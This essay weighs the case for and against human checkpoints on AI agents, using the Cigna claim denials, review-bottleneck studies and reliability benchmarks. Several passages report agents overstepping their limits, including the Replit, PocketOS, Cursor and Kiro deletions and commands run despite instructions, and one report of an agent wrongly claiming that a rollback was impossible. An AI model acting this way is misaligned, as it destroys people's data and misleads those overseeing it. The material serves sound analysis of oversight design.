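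A reviewer who can only stop an action can't do this kind of damage. In Anthropic's experiment, a tester's refusal could not let a dangerous command through, so adding people to the automated reviewer could raise the catch rate but not lower it. The drawback would be the harmless commands they stopped by mistake.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Human reviewers can also sign off on a system's decisions while checking almost nothing. In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported on how the health insurer Cigna denied certain claims. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses Cigna would cover it for. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denial. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without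 opening the patients' files, and one recalled that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that rate.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. When the patient appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside doctor then reviewed his medical record and concluded that the test was justified, and Cigna paid.

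Cigna told ProPublica that the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect", and that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings. It also said that the review takes place after treatment and so doesn't deny anyone care. In a public statement, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx uses software to match codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and applies to a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. The company later told ProPublica that it passed any savings on to its clients.

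The doctors would have signed a language model's denials in the same way, although PxDx is closer to older automation, whose rules anyone can read, than to an AI agent. The documents show how fast the doctors signed, but not how many denials were wrong. If the list was accurate, most of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's policies. Still, nobody could find an exception in 1.2 seconds, and patients were unlikely to reveal many, since Cigna expected only 5% of them to appeal.

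The dispute is also in court. A California judge let part of a class action against Cigna proceed because the company itself requires a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the same judge accepted Cigna's argument that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx denied their treatment. The joint filing *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026) shows that the two sides were still exchanging evidence in August 2026.

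### Conditions under which review works

Reviewers seem to do better with fewer, larger decisions, which may be one reason Claude Code's users reject its plans far more often than its individual requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention.

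At the refund desk described earlier, 6 of the 300 daily proposals are wrong. A worker who sees all 300 and catches 10% of the errors stops fewer than one a day. Suppose the shop instead sends the worker only 30 cases, chosen by a rule that picks up four of the six errors. With ten times as long for each case, the worker might catch 70% of those four, or almost three a day. The other two errors go out unreviewed, so the gain depends on how many errors the rule picks up.

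*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants people to review only higher-impact or uncertain actions, while Perplexity and Anthropic call approval fatigue a core vulnerability. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down. A company that expects such attacks needs to limit the number of approval requests as well as improve them.

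Rules written in advance help only if they decide what the agent may do, rather than leaving the decision for later. Yan let a third group write standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about an action the user hadn't requested, group members approved it two times out of three. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered.

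Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. The refund worker should see the customer's photo and the shop's own record of the order as well as the agent's summary. In the system Hossain and colleagues propose, a separate recorder tracks what the agent does and where each file came from, without relying on the agent's description. The outside doctor in the Cigna case also had the patient's record. But independent evidence isn't sufficient, since the radiologists had the mammogram and many still followed the AI's suggestion. One possible remedy is to have reviewers record a judgement before seeing the AI's, at least in a sample of cases.

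Feedback may also help. Halfway through the coding study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their first three solutions had done. The share of hidden defects participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may account for some of that. Most companies can't give reviewers this kind of feedback because they don't know which approvals were mistakes. They could use Anthropic's method of planting a few known errors among the real cases, ensuring that approving them has no effect, and counting how many the reviewers stop.

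## What is the case for removing human checkpoints?

The case for removing human checkpoints rests on five claims: review limits how much a company can produce, some decisions can't wait for a person, AI systems are now reliable enough on bounded tasks, routine approvals use up attention that harder cases need, and competitors will move faster. Together they give companies good reason to take people out of many individual approvals, but only the reliability claim could justify having nobody check anything.

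Most people who make this case stand to gain from it. Developers want fewer interruptions, and their employers want more output from the same staff. Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents, and consultants sell help with adopting them.

### Review as a limit on output

The best evidence comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer publicly set engineers a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that rise was a company-wide trend, and after allowing for it, the paper's main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's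 output by 1.46.

Reviewers couldn't keep up, as the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company gave more of the reviewing to AI tools, and late in the period it began approving some changes automatically.

| Share of pull requests | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
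| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Merged into the shared code | 91% | 85% |

The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The total number of changes also grew 3.1-fold, so the number without human review grew roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11).

He and colleagues found evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But the researchers point out that these measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain, and they don't rule out a slower decline.

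The study also can't show how much of the extra output came from relaxing review, because no comparable team kept full human review. But AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of the same size by the same author. That fits the idea that human review is a bottleneck, although the AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

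Anthropic makes a more direct claim for its automated reviewer, saying that Team and Enterprise users who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests than those who don't. The company hasn't explained how it made the comparison, and the most productive developers may be the most likely to turn auto mode on. At the company He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI tools were already submitting far more than their colleagues, by nearly two standard deviations, before they adopted the tools.

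Even if auto mode caused the whole 25%, that would be little evidence about the effect of removing review of finished work, because auto mode replaces approval of the agent's individual actions. Engineers at Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro, two customers that Anthropic names, still receive finished pull requests for review.

### How a queue builds up

A small increase in work can cause a long delay at a checkpoint. In a simple model of a queue, cases arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in order, spending a random amount of time on each. If the reviewer can handle *c* cases a day and *a* cases arrive, the average time from arrival to decision is 1 ÷ (*c* − *a*) days. The table assumes a capacity of 100 cases in an eight-hour day.

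| Arrivals a day | Spare capacity | Average time to a decision | Average number of cases in the queue or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 24 minutes | 4 |
| 95 | 5 | 96 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 1 | 8 hours | 99 |

When arrivals rise from 80 to 95, an increase of only 19%, the average case takes four times as long because spare capacity falls from 20 to 5. An agent that prepares slightly more work can therefore make reviewers seem much slower.

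The reviewer still finishes all 95 cases, however. Below 100 arrivals a day, review slows each case but doesn't reduce the number completed. The backlog grows without limit, and review caps output, only when arrivals exceed 100 a day.

The company can also fix the delay without giving up review entirely. If it lets 15 of the 95 cases through unreviewed, the average time for the rest returns to 24 minutes. It gets the same result by raising capacity to 115, with a better screen or some part-time help.

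### More code, fewer releases

Faster approval is also worth less if the extra work never becomes a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public activity and Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. Developers who had adopted every type of tool in the study, including autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes) but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but judging by ratings and downloads, people didn't spend more time with them in total.

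Demirer and colleagues explain this with a production chain in which people still do some of the stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose the two start out equally important at some stage. The model then gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, it rises by only 26%.

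This result could also support removing checkpoints, because reviewing pull requests is one of the human steps that slow software delivery. But people also decide what to build and when to release it, and customers have to want it. If a company removes review, one of these limits output instead. The study doesn't cover software companies write for internal use, where finding customers matters less and the gains could be larger.

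### Decisions that lose their value

Some decisions are useless if they come late. When a thief pays with a stolen card, the bank has about a second to refuse. An employee who reads the alert an hour later can ask for the money back but can't stop the payment. If an intruder is copying files from a laptop, and the security system has to wait an hour for permission to disconnect the laptop, all the files may already be gone.

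Anthropic describes actions inside the company that its automated reviewer blocked before they took effect. In one case, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running software) and delete jobs training AI models on hundreds of processors. A person only monitoring a log would have had very little time to react.

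However, in both cases the agent could also have waited for a person, and the delay would have mattered little. These cases are better evidence for checking before an action than for removing human review, and a vendor chose both of them.

Urgency mostly justifies letting a system stop things without prior approval. A bank can lift a hold on a card, and a technician can reconnect a laptop, so a person can review the decision afterwards. That review still matters, because a traveller whose card stops working abroad needs somebody who can correct the mistake quickly. A $20,000 payment to a supplier is harder to undo and rarely as urgent. Most refunds, invoices and job applications could wait the 96 minutes that a case takes at the busy desk described above, with little loss.

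### Reliability on bounded tasks

AI agents have become much better at ordinary office work. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) repeats a test of 690 workplace tasks, such as sending emails. The best agent in March 2024, GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks and took a harmful action nobody had asked for in 26%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 98% and took such an action in 1.9%. The researchers had revised the test in between, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

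Whether a rate of 1.9% is low enough depends on how much harm each action does. At a refund desk with 300 cases a day, it would mean about six harmful actions every day. The shop might accept that if each one cost it $40, but probably not if one of them sent a customer's medical details to a stranger. *WorkBench Revisited* found that some of the remaining errors were basic and caused irreversible harm.

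AI agents do worse on longer business tasks. *BizAgentBench* (2026) counts a run as a success only if the agent reaches the goal, follows the required process and obeys every safeguard, such as a rule to leave certain records alone. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 64.0% of its runs, and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%.

Claude Opus 5 broke a process or protection rule in only 4% of its runs. In another 32%, it followed the rules but didn't achieve the goal, which a company may find easier to notice and repair than a broken rule. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all three repeated runs on only 40% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, that figure would have been about 23% (0.613³), so its failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks. A company that knows which kinds of task fail can send those to a person and let the rest run without review.

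An agent would be easier to supervise if it could recognise the cases it is likely to get wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. They asked the agents to rate their own confidence and tested whether the ratings separated successes from failures. Recent models were generally better at this in simulated customer service, but not on a more open-ended test of web research and file handling, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Exception-based review that relies on an agent's confidence ratings may therefore work for customer service but not for open-ended research.

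Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. In their customer service test, which had only 26 tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. They argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. The study didn't include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.

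Claims about reliability often cite the length of the tasks that agents can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures a task by how long it takes a human expert. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing METR's data, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes an expert about 12 hours. It had an 80% chance of completing one that takes an expert about 70 minutes, with a margin of error from 27 to 170 minutes.

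Even an 80% success rate is far too low for most unreviewed work. A logistic curve (S-shaped on a logarithmic scale of task length) drawn through those two points puts Claude Opus 4.6's chance of success at 95% on a five-minute task, and at 99% only on tasks of about 20 seconds. This is a rough extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

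METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work, since they come with full instructions and clear scoring. But newer models do better than Claude Opus 4.6, and a company can make its own workflow cleaner by fixing the steps and limiting the tools. Forecasters expect more progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave even odds that an AI system would reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. Among superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, the median date was 2028.

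### A team that made human review optional

One OpenAI team has gone further than most companies in removing human checkpoints. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote about a million lines. Agents review each other's changes and often merge their own. People may review a pull request but don't have to.

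Three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. The team estimates the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product.

Lopopolo justifies the light review by saying that in such a system "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This argument depends heavily on the setting. The product was an internal beta with a few outside testers, so a bug inconvenienced colleagues who could report it. The engineers also wrote strict rules, enforced by automatic checks, about how parts of the code may depend on each other. A commentary on Martin Fowler's software website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, links this approach to "relocating rigor", which means moving the care people used to take over each change into the design and the tests.

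Skipping review also meant that the engineers at first spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote down their standards and had agents look for violations and propose repairs. A person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. Lopopolo doesn't know whether the code will stay coherent over several years, and warns that the approach may not work elsewhere without similar investment.

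The account gives output but no defect rate, and a team whose employer sells Codex estimated the tenfold saving. The study by He and colleagues is more independent and covers a company with paying customers, but a person still reviewed two thirds of the pull requests there. Neither case shows what would happen if an insurer or a bank stopped reviewing decisions about its customers.

### Attention as a scarce resource

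People catch few errors when they approve one routine request after another, as the experiments in the previous section showed. Advocates of fewer checkpoints conclude that a company should stop asking for these approvals and save its reviewers for difficult cases.

The study by He and colleagues supports part of this argument. As the workload doubled, the median reviewer approved about twice as many pull requests without comment but still commented on about three a month. The extra approvals may have taken little time, but they probably added little protection.

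The steady number of comments also counts against the argument, since routine approvals don't seem to have reduced careful reviewing. We can't tell whether reviewers would have written more comments if they had fewer approvals to give. A company may also employ fewer reviewers when the workload falls, in which case difficult decisions would get no extra attention.

The gain also depends on how well a rule can pick out the difficult cases in advance, as with the refund worker in the previous section.

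### Pressure from competitors

If a rival answers claims in a minute, an insurer that takes two days may lose customers even if its decisions are better. In the Avanade survey, 87% of managers said their company needs to authorise AI initiatives faster to stay competitive, according to Help Net Security. Of that group, 91% also said their company needs more effective ways to approve, monitor and control AI, so about 79% of all respondents wanted both (0.87 × 0.91).

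A company could authorise AI initiatives faster and still have a person check every payment, because "authorisation" may mean the months that a committee takes to approve a new project. The managers were also more likely to put strong governance and responsible use among their highest priorities (45%) than deploying AI as quickly as possible (26%).

Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. We can't say that speed caused these problems without the same figures for slower companies, but a company that copies a faster rival may also repeat its mistakes.

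Even enthusiasts for autonomy tend to stop short of removing people. In *The shift from workflow automation to autonomous enterprises*, Gorpynich, chief technology officer of the technology company Star, urges companies to identify which decisions can "safely move closer to execution". He sets out five levels of company autonomy. He thinks a realistic goal for the next two to five years is to move from the second level, where AI acts within limits and people handle exceptions, to the third, where agents coordinate across departments. At the fifth level, people still act as the board and the authority on ethics and risk.

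### Removing review or moving it

The arguments about output and attention both depend on human review being valuable and scarce. If it were worthless, there would be no reason to save it for harder cases. They therefore support reviewing fewer cases, or reviewing the finished result instead of each step. The argument from urgency supports reviewing after the action, for the few decisions that can't wait. Competition makes a slow check a greater disadvantage, but doesn't make it less useful.

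Perfect reliability would justify removing human checkpoints, because a person adds nothing by checking work that is always right. No current agent is that reliable, but a company can reasonably stop reviewing individual cases if mistakes are rare, do little harm, are easy to reverse, and will be noticed. OpenAI's internal product came close to meeting those conditions. Small refunds might meet them too, but overpayments and wrongly rejected job applications don't, because they can easily go unnoticed.

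*READY or Not* (2026) turns this into a testable question by asking which oversight policy meets a preset reliability target at the lowest operating cost. To answer it, a company needs to know how often the agent is wrong, which usually requires people to check cases. If staff check 300 randomly chosen cases and find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. That result applies only to the model, instructions and kinds of case in the sample. If any of these change, a company that has stopped all human review has no new sample to show whether the agent is still reliable enough to run without it.

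## What is the case for keeping human checkpoints?

The case for human checkpoints is strongest for actions that are hard to undo and decisions that someone may contest. It is weaker for long runs of routine steps, where checking the result once can work as well as approving every step. In the best-known failures, people had given the agent written rules, but nothing forced it to wait for a person's approval.

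Defenders of checkpoints argue that a person should approve at least an agent's more serious actions before they take effect, for seven reasons. Agents make small errors that add up over a long task, and some of the harm is permanent. Tests before release don't reliably show how an agent will behave in use, and one faulty system can repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases. Agents may also go beyond their instructions. Somebody has to answer for the outcome and hear complaints from the people it affects. Staff who stop doing the work also lose the skill to check it.

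### Small errors in a long task

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one error spoils the task, then the agent completes an *n*-step task correctly with probability *pⁿ*.

| Reliability of each step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| 99.8% | 98.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% |

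TechTarget's *Partial automation is the real promise of AI agents* points out that a process with 10 steps in ordinary software could become 50 smaller steps when a company breaks it down for agents. If each step is still 99% reliable, the success rate of the whole process falls from 90.4% to 60.5%. Smaller steps should be easier, though, and if each is 99.8% reliable, the process succeeds about as often as before.

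Real errors are rarely independent, and when they cluster in certain cases, the formula underestimates how many cases the agent completes. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes in 90 of every 100 cases, but gets one step in ten wrong in the other 10, which are more difficult. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, yet it completes about 90% of the 50-step cases. If a company can recognise the difficult cases, it needs human review only for those.

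Agents can also notice and repair their own errors. If an agent repairs four out of five errors before they matter, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and all 50 steps of a task succeed 90.5% of the time.

But an agent is unlikely to fix an error if nothing indicates that one has occurred. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation could not distinguish real systems from those that were safe to delete. It then deleted the live site's network, services and database, which held years of course data. Each deletion followed from the same initial mistake, so there was no separate error to notice along the way.

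Claude Code can ask for permission before actions like these, but Grigorev had let it make the changes from start to finish. He later wrote that this removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. A permission request to delete the live database would probably have alerted him, but one to "remove duplicates" might not have. He eventually restored the data with help from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

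How much a checkpoint reduces accumulated errors depends on how many the reviewer catches. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each 99% reliable. Without review, it succeeds 60.5% of the time. Now suppose a person checks each block of ten steps and corrects the errors they catch. If they catch 70% of the faulty blocks, the task succeeds 86% of the time. If they catch only 14%, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, it succeeds 65% of the time.

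Checking the finished task once, with the same 70% catch rate, works slightly better than checking five times along the way (88%). A task may have errors in several blocks, but a reviewer who sees the whole result has to notice a problem only once. Accumulated errors are therefore a good reason to check the result, but they justify approving individual steps mainly when a step can do harm before anyone sees the result or when the finished work would hide the mistake.

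### Harm that nobody can undo

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a code freeze, when nothing in the live system was supposed to change, and it had been told not to proceed without human approval.

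The software didn't enforce the freeze or the instruction, so neither was a real checkpoint. An enforced approval step would very probably have helped. Any request to change the database during a freeze is suspicious, so Lemkin wouldn't have had to pick it out from a stream of routine ones.

The data was recoverable. According to the agent's messages, a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier version, was impossible. But Lemkin later posted that "the rollback did work", LatestLY reported. The agent also produced a widely quoted confession that it had panicked and destroyed months of work. Because the agent was wrong about the rollback, its confession is poor evidence of why it deleted the data.

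A better-documented business case is the loss of a database at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the loss to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote a detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it encountered a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

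The agent deleted the volume with an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The volume held the live database and its backups, and deleting them took nine seconds. The agent was trying to fix a problem when it did this, so an agent's ability to fix problems unaided isn't always reassuring.

The agent had written rules against running destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and Crane's account mentions no approval request from Cursor. A human reviewer would have seen a command to delete a volume identified only by a string of letters and digits. A careful reviewer might have refused because the task didn't call for deleting anything, but the string didn't show that the volume held live data. Crane proposes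 requiring a person to type the volume's name or confirm the deletion by text message or email, so that an agent can't complete the step alone.

Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). But before then, the rental companies had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars on the Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

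Making a deletion reversible may protect a company better than asking someone to approve it. Railway already gave people 48 hours to cancel a deletion made through its website, and after this incident it extended the delay to deletions made by software. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the delay would have saved his data without anyone having to approve the deletion. Replit also responded with technical changes, including automatic separation of test and live databases, though it promised a planning-only mode too.

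Data deleted by an AI agent can't always be fully recovered. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and that backups restored only part of the data. He presents the case as a lesson about the danger of unlimited permissions, which suggests that the agent had no enforced checkpoint. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an unsupervised agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show weeks before its release. An approval step could have helped in both cases if it had shown the reviewer that the database was live or the season was finished. A separate, complete backup would have helped even if no one was paying attention.

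A delay doesn't help when an action has to take effect at once, and a backup can't undo the disclosure of a customer's medical details to a stranger. This argument therefore supports prior approval for a fairly short list of actions, such as disclosing personal data or sending a large payment. For most changes to a company's own records, an undo period would be cheaper and probably safer.

### What tests before release miss

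METR found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI-written solutions that passed a prominent coding test, Nolan reports. Similarly, most respondents to VentureBeat's August survey whose companies test AI before release said that something had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers, Plumb reported. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that only 5% of respondents fully trusted the automated evaluations that would let an agent's change go live without human review.

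Tests fall short partly because they can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one case in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random cases has a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). A retailer with 20,000 refunds a month would encounter that fault about twice a month. Real cases also differ from test cases in ways the testers didn't think of, and a larger test of the same kind wouldn't fix that.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway's chief executive said that it shouldn't have been possible and that "we have evals for this". Those evaluations hadn't prevented it. Railway had no human checkpoint for the deletion, and a confirmation step there could have stopped it even if nobody had predicted this particular failure.

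David Loker of CodeRabbit, a code review company, told Nolan that an AI assistant had written code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about CodeRabbit's own system. He said the code might have passed a quick review but would have taken down the database in live use. CodeRabbit didn't release it, so some check worked, though Nolan doesn't say whether a person or a program found the fault.

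However, a person who approves a change before release is also making a prediction. Loker's example suggests that a quick human review can miss the same fault as an automatic test, because both check the code before it runs in the live system. Many software companies release a change to a small share of customers first and withdraw it if errors rise, which reveals problems that neither testers nor reviewers expected. This premise therefore supports monitoring agents in use more than approving their work beforehand.

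### One mistake in thousands of cases

Suppose 2% of a retailer's 20,000 monthly refund decisions are wrong. If forty clerks handle them, the 400 errors will have many causes, since one clerk misreads dates and another is too strict about photographs. If one AI agent handles them, all 400 could come from a single misreading of the policy, such as treating refurbished goods as non-refundable, and everyone who asks for a refund on refurbished goods would get the wrong answer. With clerks, a customer could call again and speak to someone who knew the policy. An update to the model can also introduce a new error into every relevant case overnight.

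In Cigna's system for denying claims, one diagnosis wrongly left off the accepted list would have led to a denial for every affected patient. Doctors were the checkpoint and signed each denial, but they signed far too quickly to notice such a pattern. A slower review of a few hundred patients' records might have revealed one.

A repeated mistake is also easier to find and fix than 400 unrelated ones. If the retailer checks one refund decision in a hundred at random, and the reviewer recognises the error, the company will catch it after about 100 wrong decisions on average. It can then correct the rule and search its records for every other customer who bought refurbished goods. Correcting the clerks' errors would take forty separate conversations. Human errors are also less varied than the premise implies, since clerks share a training manual and often the same prejudices.

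For refunds, this supports reviewing a regular sample of decisions. Requiring human approval of every case is easier to justify when 100 wrong decisions would be far too many, such as when an agent recommends doses of medicine. Even then, the reviewer has to judge each case independently to avoid repeating the agent's mistakes.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

The PocketOS agent deleted a volume although nobody had asked it to delete anything. Tests before release miss some faults, but they may reveal a model's tendency to go beyond its given scope before customers encounter it. If an AI company finds this tendency in a new model, and people there weigh the results and decide against release, their decision is a human checkpoint that protects every potential customer.

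If the company released the model anyway, individual customers' approvals would be much weaker protection. The person approving an action has to notice when it goes beyond the task, and people often miss this.

Sometimes the checkpoint fails. Crane cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed an instruction not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged it but then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which Cursor markets as limiting the agent to reading until a person approves. This checkpoint would probably have stopped the commands if the software had enforced it.

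Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, so the problem isn't limited to a few famous incidents. But we can't calculate a failure rate from that count without knowing how many agents ran without trouble. Cyera also sells security products for AI, which gives it a commercial interest in reporting these failures.

Limiting an agent's access often deals with this problem better than requiring human approval. If Railway's tokens had been restricted to particular operations, the PocketOS agent could have changed web addresses but not deleted a volume. Such a limit doesn't depend on a reviewer staying alert, and the agent can't get around it by persuasion. Crane similarly wrote that system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) are "advisory, not enforcing".

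But somebody has to set the limits in advance, and they can get them wrong, just as Crane unknowingly stored a token with far too much power. Human approval is most useful for actions nobody anticipated. To get that benefit, a company has to block everything it hasn't explicitly allowed and send the blocked actions to a person, because an action allowed by default never reaches a reviewer.

### Someone to answer for it, and someone to appeal to

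The sixth premise is that a person has to be accountable for an AI agent's decisions, because the agent can't lose its job, pay compensation or apologise in any way that matters. This is partly about legal liability, but companies also need to know whose job it was to prevent a mistake if they want to prevent the next one.

An AWS outage in December 2025 led to a public dispute about who was responsible. Engineers had been using Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It also said the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one region and led to no customer inquiries.

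Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people before it makes such changes, according to *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (Hart, 2026). But it had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected because of a human error, so it acted without that sign-off. Two people asked to approve deleting a live environment would probably have questioned it. Amazon seems to agree that another person would help, because it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

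The main objection to using checkpoints for accountability comes from Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. For example, a support worker who has to approve 300 refunds a day would be blamed for mistakes because their name is beside each one in the log, although a manager set the pace.

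Amazon's explanation of another failure raises the same concern. Its shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour outage that kept customers from checking out. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) reports Amazon's statement that none involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. Amazon said that incident happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

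A person was therefore already in the loop, and the checkpoint didn't help. A second reviewer relying on the same wiki might not have helped either. CNBC described internal documents that announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, but Amazon denied adding new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* also reports a denial that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off for every AI-assisted change.

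Amazon may well be right that an engineer made a mistake in each case, but that explanation leaves out whoever let an agent inherit its operator's permissions or left an outdated wiki where an agent would use it. Elish's objection suggests that the people who set an agent's limits and the reviewers' workload should be accountable for those choices, and that reviewers should be accountable only for decisions they had the time, information and authority to refuse.

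People affected by a decision need someone who can review their case and change the outcome. This doesn't require a person to approve the decision beforehand. A shop could let its AI agent refuse refunds on its own and have staff review every complaint. An AI system could review the complaints instead, but if it misread the policy the same way the agent did, the customer would get the same wrong answer again.

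Human appeals have limits as well. The Cigna doctor who heard the appeal over the vitamin D test upheld the denial, and the company expected few patients to appeal at all. If most people accept a wrong decision without complaint, appeals can't replace checking, and a company that measures its errors by counting appeals will underestimate them.

### Staff who no longer do the work

The seventh premise extends Bainbridge's argument that people who only supervise a machine lose the experience they need to correct it. Experience seems to matter in software. Nolan cites a July 2025 Fastly survey in which senior engineers released nearly 2.5 times as much AI-generated code as junior engineers, and explains that senior engineers are better at catching mistakes. Nearly 30% of the senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of the junior engineers.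 This may be because the junior engineers had fewer faults to fix or because they noticed fewer of them.

If companies stop giving beginners the work that once trained them, they'll eventually run short of people who can find the faults. Keeping checkpoints wouldn't necessarily prevent that. An engineer at Amazon told Nolan that people rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether", and that even skilled staff are moving into a review role. Someone who approves an agent's code all day isn't practising writing it. To keep the skill, a company would have to give people some cases to do from start to finish, even if the agent could do them faster. But companies may reasonably let a skill go if a reliable test can replace it, as most did with long division.

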